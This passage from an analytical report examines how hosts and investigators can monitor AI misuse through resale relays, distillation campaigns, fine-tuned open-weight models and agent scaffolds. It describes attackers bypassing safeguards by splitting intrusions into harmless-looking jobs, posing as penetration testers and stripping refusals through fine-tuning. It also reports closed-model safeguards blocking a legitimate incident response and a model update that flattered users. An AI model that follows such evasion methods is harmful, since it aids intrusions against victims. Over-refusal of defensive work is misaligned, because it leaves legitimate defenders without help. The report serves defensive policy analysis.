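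Not all of the failures are evidence of fraud, however. In four of the 11, the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same developer, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Fingerprinting also misses some problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs, even though the fingerprint at all three services matched that model. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, and they don't extend their results to the 14 services they did not test.

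*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested a broader set of 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The researchers selected factual questions that the official models answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, then compared the relays' scores with those of fresh answers from the official APIs. Seven of the ten cheap relays scored noticeably differently from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. With so few services, this gap could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

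When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven had gained or lost a flag, so passing one check is weak evidence of what a relay will deliver a month later. In the first round, four relays also returned requests to use tools (such as a program that runs code) that the instructions had disabled, but none did in the second round. The team found no malicious additions in the 3,332 answers it screened, but its simple, harmless requests might not trigger an attack aimed at agents that hold passwords.

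In their billing check, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which hosts charge. The relays may have overstated the count to charge more, or they may have added hidden text to each request. If they added text, the host's abuse logs contain instructions that the customer never wrote.

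Wu and colleagues sent every request from the United States and included only services with English interfaces that accepted cards or PayPal. Their sample therefore excludes relays like Poison Claude, which take payment in cryptocurrency, and provides little evidence about criminal sellers.

Users' requests do not always go to the model they think they are using, which can hide misuse from a model's developer or reveal it. One criminal group advertised cheap Claude access but sent its customers' traffic to another model while stealing their Anthropic credentials. Any customer who misused the service would have thought they were using Claude, but Anthropic would have had no log of it. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, did the reverse: according to Anthropic, they forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude without telling them. One request came from a user, probably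 affiliated with the Chinese military, who thought Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing surveillance footage of a targeted individual. Anthropic could read the request even though the user had never chosen an Anthropic model. An investigator who seizes a suspect's computer should therefore treat the model name in its settings as a lead to check with that model's host, and should not rule out other hosts.

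### Detection across thousands of accounts

The largest documented uses of pooled accounts are campaigns to copy models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is common and legitimate, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Most requests in a copying campaign look like ordinary coding or reasoning tasks, so a host can recognise the campaign only by connecting the requests.

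In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which a small company's software could easily send.

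Moonshot's traffic was spread even more thinly. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. No sensible usage limit would catch such an account. But accounts in the same campaign often have something in common. Alibaba's system added the same fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning, and a repeated instruction is easy to match across accounts. Anthropic also looks for irregular activity in account metadata, and Google's threat researchers recommend network data for spotting relays. Anthropic then tries to trace a whole group of accounts to one organisation, because banning them individually achieves little.

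Even a mass ban may not stop a well-prepared group. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, another Chinese company. Finding a cluster of linked accounts may therefore identify the relay network but not its customer. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, but these companies are its competitors, and outsiders can't check the attribution against Anthropic's logs.

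Success against distillation is also a poor guide to success against other misuse. A company that wants training data has to send a huge number of similar requests, which the host can match to each other. Someone planning a single intrusion through the same relay needs far fewer. The host may shut down the relay's accounts and accidentally cut off the intruder, along with many people who only wanted cheap coding help.

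Stolen keys make linking accounts even harder, because each account has a genuine owner and history. In October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, which stores users' keys for several AI providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that affected users found charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, and that OpenCode described the incident as a large-scale distillation attack.

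Better safeguards on one model can also shift misuse to other models. Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, first tried to distil the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model. After Fable's safeguards degraded the results, Zhipu employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protections.

### Remedies and their burdens

Identity checks make it more expensive to open fraudulent accounts in bulk. Anthropic asks for identification for a few uses, and can also require it when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail. Most customers never face a check, because suspicious activity triggers them.

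The main weakness of identity checks is that they verify the account holder, who may not be the user. Someone who steals a key or session gets access after the real owner has passed the check. A relay can also use accounts whose holders are genuine and live in supported countries. The group that attacked thirty AI companies also tricked victims into completing real identity checks on other services while it captured the verified sessions. Checking identity at each new session would stop more thieves, but it would constantly inconvenience legitimate customers, and automated software can't complete the checks.

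An honest user in an unsupported country, such as a student in Tehran, gives the host a reason to refuse her if she shows where she lives, however harmless her work is. If she turns to a relay, its operator may copy her prompts and substitute a different model, and her traffic helps hide the misusers in the same pool. Most researchers whose papers Zhang and colleagues surveyed worked in places such as China where access to some models is restricted. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, but ask researchers to disclose which service they used and, where possible, to verify the model. Developers could reduce the demand for relays by offering vetted researchers in these countries lawful access, though a company can't always waive the restrictions, which exist for legal and security reasons.

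Scanning for leaked keys is much less intrusive. A host or security company searches public code and web pages, and the host blocks any working keys that turn up. Google says it already detects and blocks leaked keys when someone tries to use them to reach Gemini. The burden falls mainly on careless customers, whose software may suddenly stop working. But scanning misses keys stolen from private systems. It also has to be fast, because in cases Unit 42 investigated, a relay was using exposed credentials within minutes. Stolen sessions need a different response. In August 2026, Anthropic signed affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It also warned them that the malware was still on their computers and could steal their next session.

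Spending alerts and limits can greatly reduce the damage. The Hacker News (2026) reported a user's claim that a thief had used a stolen Google Cloud key to run up $82,314 in two days on an account that normally spent $180 a month. At that average rate, a hard limit of $500 would have stopped the thief in under 20 minutes. An alert alone would have helped only if someone had seen it in time to act. Hosts often set no limit by default because cutting off a customer's software at a busy moment can also be costly.

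Attackers who take over a privileged developer account can remove the limits and disable the alerts, according to Unit 42. Unit 42 therefore recommends reviewing who holds those privileges, replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones, and accepting keys only from the company's own network. Network restrictions work well against a relay on another continent, but not against an intruder already inside the company's cloud. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who ran a credential-stealing campaign from a victim's cloud, so the requests came from legitimate addresses. Spending controls do nothing about accounts that a relay opened itself with free credits, because those accounts have no innocent owner to alert.

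Payment companies, marketplaces and web hosts can make relays harder to find and pay. Feldman argues that the US government has the tools to pursue the resellers. Those that advertise on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and take WeChat payments rely on large companies that could refuse them, but American developers have limited influence over those companies. Resellers that take cryptocurrency rely on fewer companies that could refuse them. Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic and hides their servers' addresses. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but apparently declined to act against the address that carried customers' requests.

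A closed relay is also easy to replace. Eleven of the 17 shadow APIs ran on the same family of free, open-source software, which companies also use legitimately to manage their own keys. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their study, so customers already deal with sellers that often disappear. AWS could hurt services like Poison Claude more directly by tightening access to free credits, but students and small start-ups would then have to pay for experiments that the credits now cover.

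## What can be monitored after weights are downloaded and fine-tuned?

A relay has to pass its customers' requests to a host, which can log them even if it doesn't know who sent them. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends no requests to anyone, so the developer has no account to ban and can't recall the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI models. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

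A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but users decide whether to install it, so a misuser can keep the old one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and told Moonshot. Any fix from Moonshot would leave the copies people had already downloaded unchanged.

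After users download and fine-tune a model's weights, other people can still see some of what they do with it. Publishing the modified model, sharing its outputs and renting computers to run it all leave traces outside the user's own machine.

### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can undo the safety training that teaches a model to refuse some requests. A few dozen steps on harmful examples are typically enough, where each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of examples. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has also defeated leading methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

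Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards harder to remove. Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Other researchers who attack these defences find much less resistance. *Open Technical Problems* puts the best result at only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

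Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model never acquires the knowledge. Some models built this way have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good examples to train on may be a bigger obstacle, though nobody knows how much it slows misusers. Filtering also fails if the user gives the model a textbook on the missing subject, and it may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

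People who want to misuse several recent open-weight models have little need to remove safeguards first. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the next version for Anthropic and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

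Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but government testers have had similar experiences with other open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but that repeating the task a few times was enough to get past the refusal. AISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not block work on exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

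Fine-tuning the largest models takes considerable computing power and skill, but once a well-resourced group has stripped a model's safeguards, it can publish the result for people who could not have removed them themselves. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals someone has edited out. The number of listings is little evidence of how many people use these models or why.

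### Downloads, model cards and licences

Many developers ask for contact details and agreement to a usage policy before people can download a model's weights. The developer or the hosting site then has a list of people who got the weights from the official page. If the police already have a suspect, they can check whether the name is on the list, but the list is much less useful for finding suspects. It may include millions of people, nearly all of them innocent, with contact details that nobody has checked. It also misses everyone who got the weights from a friend or another website, and it doesn't record what people did with the model.

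Most models on a hub come with a model card, where the uploader describes what the model is for, which model it derives from and how it performed in tests. Cards help honest users and researchers who study how models spread, but someone planning misuse can leave the card blank or copy one from a harmless model.

Even well-known developers disclose little that would help with monitoring. *Open Technical Problems* reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of what malicious fine-tuning could do, and none mentioned methods for tracing copies. Some developers may have done this work without describing it.

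Licences can forbid harmful uses, but they don't help anyone detect them. Once someone discovers misuse, the licence may give the developer grounds to ask a hub to remove a model. Those grounds are uncertain, because uploaders of modified models do not reliably carry over the original's restrictions, and @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. If it does not, a developer may have difficulty enforcing a licence against someone who never agreed to its terms.

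### What model hubs can see

Hub monitoring is most developed for sexual abuse imagery. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported about 265 times as many AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025 as in 2024. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews what investigators and hubs can do about such models, including those used to make intimate images of adults without their consent.

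People often adapt an image model with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that changes the model's behavior. Someone can train one on a home computer with a few pictures and share it separately from the model. Mai and colleagues cite a count of 35,000 variants on public hubs that could generate non-consensual images of individuals.

Model hubs record how often people download each file, which base model the uploader says it builds on, and any example images. Moderators can use these records to review the most popular suspicious files first, and researchers can use them to see which base models abusers prefer. Removing a problematic base model makes further variants harder to produce. But uploaders can lie, and many tools that people use to make nude images do not advertise that purpose. Hubs also can't track files once they move to private forums, messaging channels or file-sharing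 sites.

A hub could check a suspicious file by generating images with it, but this might create new abuse images of a real victim and could be a crime. Researchers have therefore developed tests that produce no images. One feeds random noise through the model with the LoRA attached and classifies the LoRA by the pattern of activity inside the network. Another measures how accurately the model reconstructs images of things it should not have learned to draw. An unusual result suggests that someone has trained the model on them.

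Both tests check for a category of content and cannot yet identify the person a LoRA imitates. This matters for images of adults, where the offence depends on depicting a real person without their consent. Researchers usually can't test detectors on real abuse material, so they use legal substitutes, and good results on those may not carry over to the real material. Someone can also combine a general image editor with a LoRA of one person's face, neither of which would look like an abuse tool on its own.

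Hubs have less evidence to judge language models by. A security company may have a use for a model that writes exploits or one that never refuses, so an uploader can truthfully describe either as a security tool. Hubs can receive thousands of new models a day, and testing each for dangerous abilities would take a lot of computing power, especially if the hub also had to test what each could do after more fine-tuning.

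### Watermarks, fingerprints and clues from closed models

A watermark in an image or text is a hidden signal that shows which model produced it. Whoever hosts a model can add one as the model generates its output. People who run a model themselves can switch off this step, so developers of open models have tried to train the watermark into the weights. Common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing the weights can make text watermarks trained this way undetectable. Results for images are mixed.

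Developers can search posted images for watermarks, but they can't see images that stay private. Police can check those images if they seize the computer that holds them. If a watermark shows that an image came from a model installed on the same computer, this is some evidence that the owner made the image rather than downloaded it. The watermark doesn't normally identify the user, because it is the same for everyone who downloads the model.

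Fingerprinting compares the weights or behaviour of two models to find out whether one derives from the other, even if the uploader has renamed it. A hub could use it to find altered copies of a model it has already removed. Comparing two models takes little compute, but tracing how all the models on a hub are related would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work less well on models merged from several parents or trained on another model's outputs, and a determined uploader can try to disguise a model's origin. Mai and colleagues note that nobody has tested how reliable these methods are at scale.

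The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also suggests studying misuse of comparable closed models, whose hosts have logs. If Anthropic sees more people asking Claude to help them move through a company's network, people with downloaded models are probably trying it too. This evidence can help developers decide what to test before their next release. It can't show how many people do the same with open models, and it may miss tasks people avoid on monitored services because they expect to be caught.

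### Can these models be monitored at all?

Most of these signals appear after someone shares a model or its output. Suppose a man downloads an image model and trains a LoRA on photographs of a colleague. If he keeps everything on his own computer, the only outside record is of the download, which looks like thousands of others. If he uploads the LoRA, the hub can screen it and his colleague can ask for its removal, though hubs have no established way to verify such a request without generating more images of her. If he shares the pictures, other people can report them, and a watermark may reveal which model made them. If the police seize his computer, the LoRA file may contain a record of how he trained it and a description of the photographs.

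Someone who uses a downloaded language model to plan a network intrusion, and shares nothing, avoids almost all of this monitoring. Evidence then has to come from the victim's network or from whoever supplies the computing power. Suppliers matter because few people own the hardware to run the best open models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Most people who want to use it will have to rent hardware or use a hosted version, and the company providing either may be able to monitor them.

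Smaller open models, however, score well below the top of a widely used index. The same article reports that the best one that fits on one server is 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points behind. These gaps may not last, since the research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year.

It is almost impossible to monitor a careful person who uses an open-weight model for a task a small model can handle. Some monitoring is possible when people need the largest models, and those who publish modified models or share what they make can be monitored.

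### How long monitoring closed models protects

If open models were years behind closed ones, monitoring closed models would cover nearly all dangerous uses. Several groups have measured the gap by finding when a closed model first performed as well as a given open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures cyber ability, and its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures general ability. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

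| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | An index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | An index of general ability | About 2–6 months when the weights come out |
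| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |

The estimates differ partly because models are better at some things than others. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months old. Results for GLM-5.3 vary even more. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

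The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, intentionally or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar task.

Raschka dates an open model from the day its developer publishes the weights. This is the right date for monitoring because until then users have to go through a host. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API before publishing the weights (Willison, 2026). When the weights came out, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model with a similar score. By December 3, no better open model had replaced it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka compares open models only with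 closed models that the public can use, so the lag could be longer if he included models that developers reserve for selected customers.

For cyber misuse, the most relevant estimates, from AISI and Barry, together put open models 4–7 months behind closed ones. AISI found a gap of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the period in which monitoring closed models offers protection has become shorter. Suppose a closed model becomes the first to find a certain kind of flaw in January, and an open model can do the same in June. Until June, anyone who wants an AI model's help finding such flaws has to use a closed one, and its host may notice. After June, monitoring the closed model catches only those who still choose to use it.

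Many misusers will probably keep using hosted models even when they could download open ones. The people behind the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse chose Claude when fairly capable open models were already available. But a host that blocks a well-prepared attacker can no longer assume that the attacker has lost access to a capable model.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic used it to give Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders still have to get the fixes to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. Attackers could do this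 with a downloaded model without a host seeing their requests, so software makers need to deliver fixes faster.

### The case for open release

The lack of monitoring is one of the main reasons legitimate users want open weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company or worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model. Running the model locally also prevents outside companies from checking what the hospital's staff ask. A rule requiring every copy to report its use to the developer would remove much of this privacy, and misusers could disable the reporting.

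Open weights also let outsiders examine a model in ways that closed developers rarely allow. Anthropic's researchers could alter GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, then test how much ability remained, without Zhipu's permission. An outside researcher would need Anthropic's cooperation to do the same to Claude. Some research into how models work internally, and into how to detect modified copies, requires access to the weights.

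Defenders sometimes need a model without restrictions. According to CBS News, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to investigate after OpenAI agents hacked into its servers. Safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to take apart the attackers' code because they misclassified them as an attack. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead, and according to @IT, it used Zhipu's GLM. A company responding to a break-in may not have time to apply for special access to a closed model, and may not want to send evidence of the attack to another company.

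In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The letter had 235 signatories within days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open ones.

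The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defence. It is weaker evidence that everyone should have the weights, because a closed developer could approve incident responders in advance and give them a less restricted model that it would still monitor. The 10,000 vulnerabilities show that this can work for defenders the developer selects. Defenders it overlooks, or who live in countries it doesn't serve, would still depend on open models.

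Staged release is a compromise between the two. Zhipu says it gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then offered broader access, including through its API, and later published the weights. While a model is available only through an API, the developer can see how people try to misuse it and can improve its safety training before publishing the weights. Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that this process did not make Zhipu's safeguards much stronger. @IT reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown across the industry, increasingly for commercial reasons. A longer delay gives defenders more time and keeps early users on services that a host can monitor.

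## What can be monitored in scaffolding built by third parties?

Both hosted and downloaded models need scaffolding to scan a network or send an email. Volunteers, security companies and attackers build much of this software, and it usually runs on the user's own computer.

### How scaffolding turns a model into an agent

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools, works in a loop and decides for itself how to do a task. A program called a controller sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model returns a step, such as fetching a web page. The controller runs the tool, stores the result and includes it in the next request. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the controller reaches a limit.

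Larger scaffolds divide the work among several agents. PentAGI is an open-source system for penetration testing, which means attacking a network, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *PentAGI* (2026), one agent coordinates three others, which do research, plan attacks and run commands. PentAGI stores what it learns in a database and summarises old conversations, so it can keep working on a long job. Users can connect it to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, or to a model on their own computer.

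Suppose a volunteer at a tourist office wants the opening hours of 200 small museums. Her scaffold stores the list and fetches each museum's website. A small model on her laptop reads 150 of the pages. The scaffold sends 40 confusing ones to a hosted model and 10 in foreign languages to another company's model, then puts all the answers in a spreadsheet.

The host of the first model receives 40 requests, each containing the text of one page and a question about opening hours. It can guess that someone is collecting museum hours, but it can't see the full list, the other 160 pages, the requests to the other models, or the spreadsheet. If the scaffold sent the whole list and all earlier results with each request, the host would see nearly everything. The host's view therefore depends on how someone else designed the software. The scaffold's author, who may have published it months earlier,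 usually sees none of this activity.

### Capability that does not come from the model

Scaffolding can also make a model more capable after its developer has finished testing it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three types of what they call "non-model gains", or improvements that don't come from the base model.

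Inference gain comes from using more computing power to answer a request, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. One such technique raised a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

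Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. The main example is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, an agent that combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised military hardware. The evidence for it is indirect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, but acknowledge that secrecy makes the effect of restricted assets very hard to estimate.

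These gains are a problem for any safety policy that relies mostly on testing a model before release, because outsiders can add them cheaply and the developer can't anticipate every scaffold that people will build. Anyone can also copy a good scaffold design once it is public, while a closed model stays on its host's computers.

Goemans and colleagues therefore propose "system governance", which would give some responsibility to the makers of unusually capable agents. Most products built on AI models add little to what the model can do, and their makers would have no duties beyond existing law. But if a company's coding or cybersecurity agent is far more capable than its base model, the company would test it for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, much as model developers do. Model developers would help by explaining what their own tests covered. The paper also considers monitoring by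 cloud companies, which could reach some users that system governance misses.

Goemans and colleagues want to keep controls on models and add to them. One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and they acknowledge that the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If that remains true, controlling access to the best models would control most of the danger. They reply that as widely available systems improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things, even if the most capable systems still need frontier models.

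Benchmarks partly support both sides. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the choice of model 2.7%, while differences between tasks explained 32%. The scaffold mostly affected token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) also found no significant difference between scaffolds, but it found a 12.7-point gap between its best and worst models.

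In other comparisons, the scaffold had a large effect on scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of coding tasks with a scaffold made for software engineering and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same change. *Mingbird* (2026) cites another study in which switching scaffolds changed the same model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

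These results are compatible if the scaffold has to suit the task but needn't be exceptional. The studies with small effects compared scaffolds that were all reasonable choices for coding. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can perform nearly as well as an elaborate one. Stronger models also seem to depend less on the scaffold, since the survey reports that scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

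This makes system governance harder to target, because if a suitable free scaffold provides most of the gain, duties on a few exceptional agents will miss most of the people who benefit. The objection is therefore fairly strong for single tasks. But scaffolding has helped real attackers most by letting one person attack many organisations at once, which these benchmarks don't measure.

### Two espionage campaigns

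Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the highest-scoring group in the study of 832 banned accounts ran its intrusions. The group, which Anthropic says was sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its scaffold connected Claude Code to standard open-source security tools and split each intrusion into small jobs, such as checking whether a password worked. Separate instances of Claude did these jobs, and each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

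The scaffold kept track of the attack, moved it from one stage to the next and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

Anthropic could see more than the individual jobs. Claude received thousands of requests, peaking at several operations per second, faster than any person could type. It took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. Claude also wrote detailed notes on the campaign's progress, which necessarily passed through Anthropic's service. Investigators took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as they found them. They could not see any use of other companies' models, and had only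 partial evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams.

Each target could see the intrusions in its own network if it looked, but it couldn't see who else the group had targeted. Anthropic could link the targets to the same group, and it notified those affected where appropriate.

Anthropic disclosed another such campaign in September 2026, by a group it calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. Its operators wrote Claude Code "skills", reusable files of instructions, for jobs such as registering web domains and sending phishing emails. Some agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and if so, others rebuilt it. People chose the targets and refined the skills, but some jobs,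 such as renewing stolen access tokens, ran on a schedule without anyone present.

Anthropic could observe the planning, the target lists and the repeated changes to the malware. A security company that found one version on a victim's computer would not have known that agents were already preparing the next. But outsiders could see other parts of the attack without access to Claude. In July, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described how the attackers redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to servers that offered them malware. Microsoft could have found this from network traffic and infected devices, whichever model the attackers had used.

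### Scaffolding that anyone can download

Attackers no longer have to build scaffolding themselves. Anthropic found that public frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the scaffolding from the November 2025 campaign. It also found that several operations in its 2026 report used such frameworks or modified versions of them, including the hacktivist's attacks on European political parties and the campaign that targeted about thirty AI companies. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that Google tracked an attacker who used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia.

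The most widely reported example is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers have used it since at least August, and some went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

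ARTEX has no built-in model, so users connect it to Claude, GPT or one of several others. The FBI examined copies controlled by attackers and found that they most often used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no obvious safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Anthropic and OpenAI can't log requests sent to DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek can if the requests go through its own service.

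### Recognising a scaffold from its traffic

A host can look for scaffolds it already knows. A public framework tends to send the same instructions and tool descriptions with each request, so a host could download ARTEX, record its requests and search for matching ones across accounts. This takes little effort and should catch people who run the software unchanged. It will miss versions with rewritten instructions and private frameworks the host has never seen.

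Patterns of behaviour are harder to disguise than particular wording. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing signals to detect long sequences of steps without human involvement, the use of connected tools, and cases where the model itself decides where to go next in a network. These signals require enough linked requests to reveal a sequence, which a host won't have if it stores nothing or if the scaffold spreads the work over many accounts.

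Defenders can recognise some scaffolds when they are used in an attack. In Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's researchers say that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and are easier to catch because of the traffic and code they leave behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google has deployed detection rules for ARTEX but expects attackers to become stealthier.

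The fullest record is usually on the operator's own computer, and the operator's mistakes sometimes expose it to investigators. Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found Claude Code session histories, ARTEX settings and Claude's memory files in open folders on servers used in the South Korean attacks. The user had asked the AI to write a CV that listed the attacks' results as a security researcher's achievements, but CrowdStrike could not establish whether the personal details in it were real. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found a different attacker's instructions and knowledge files on another exposed server.

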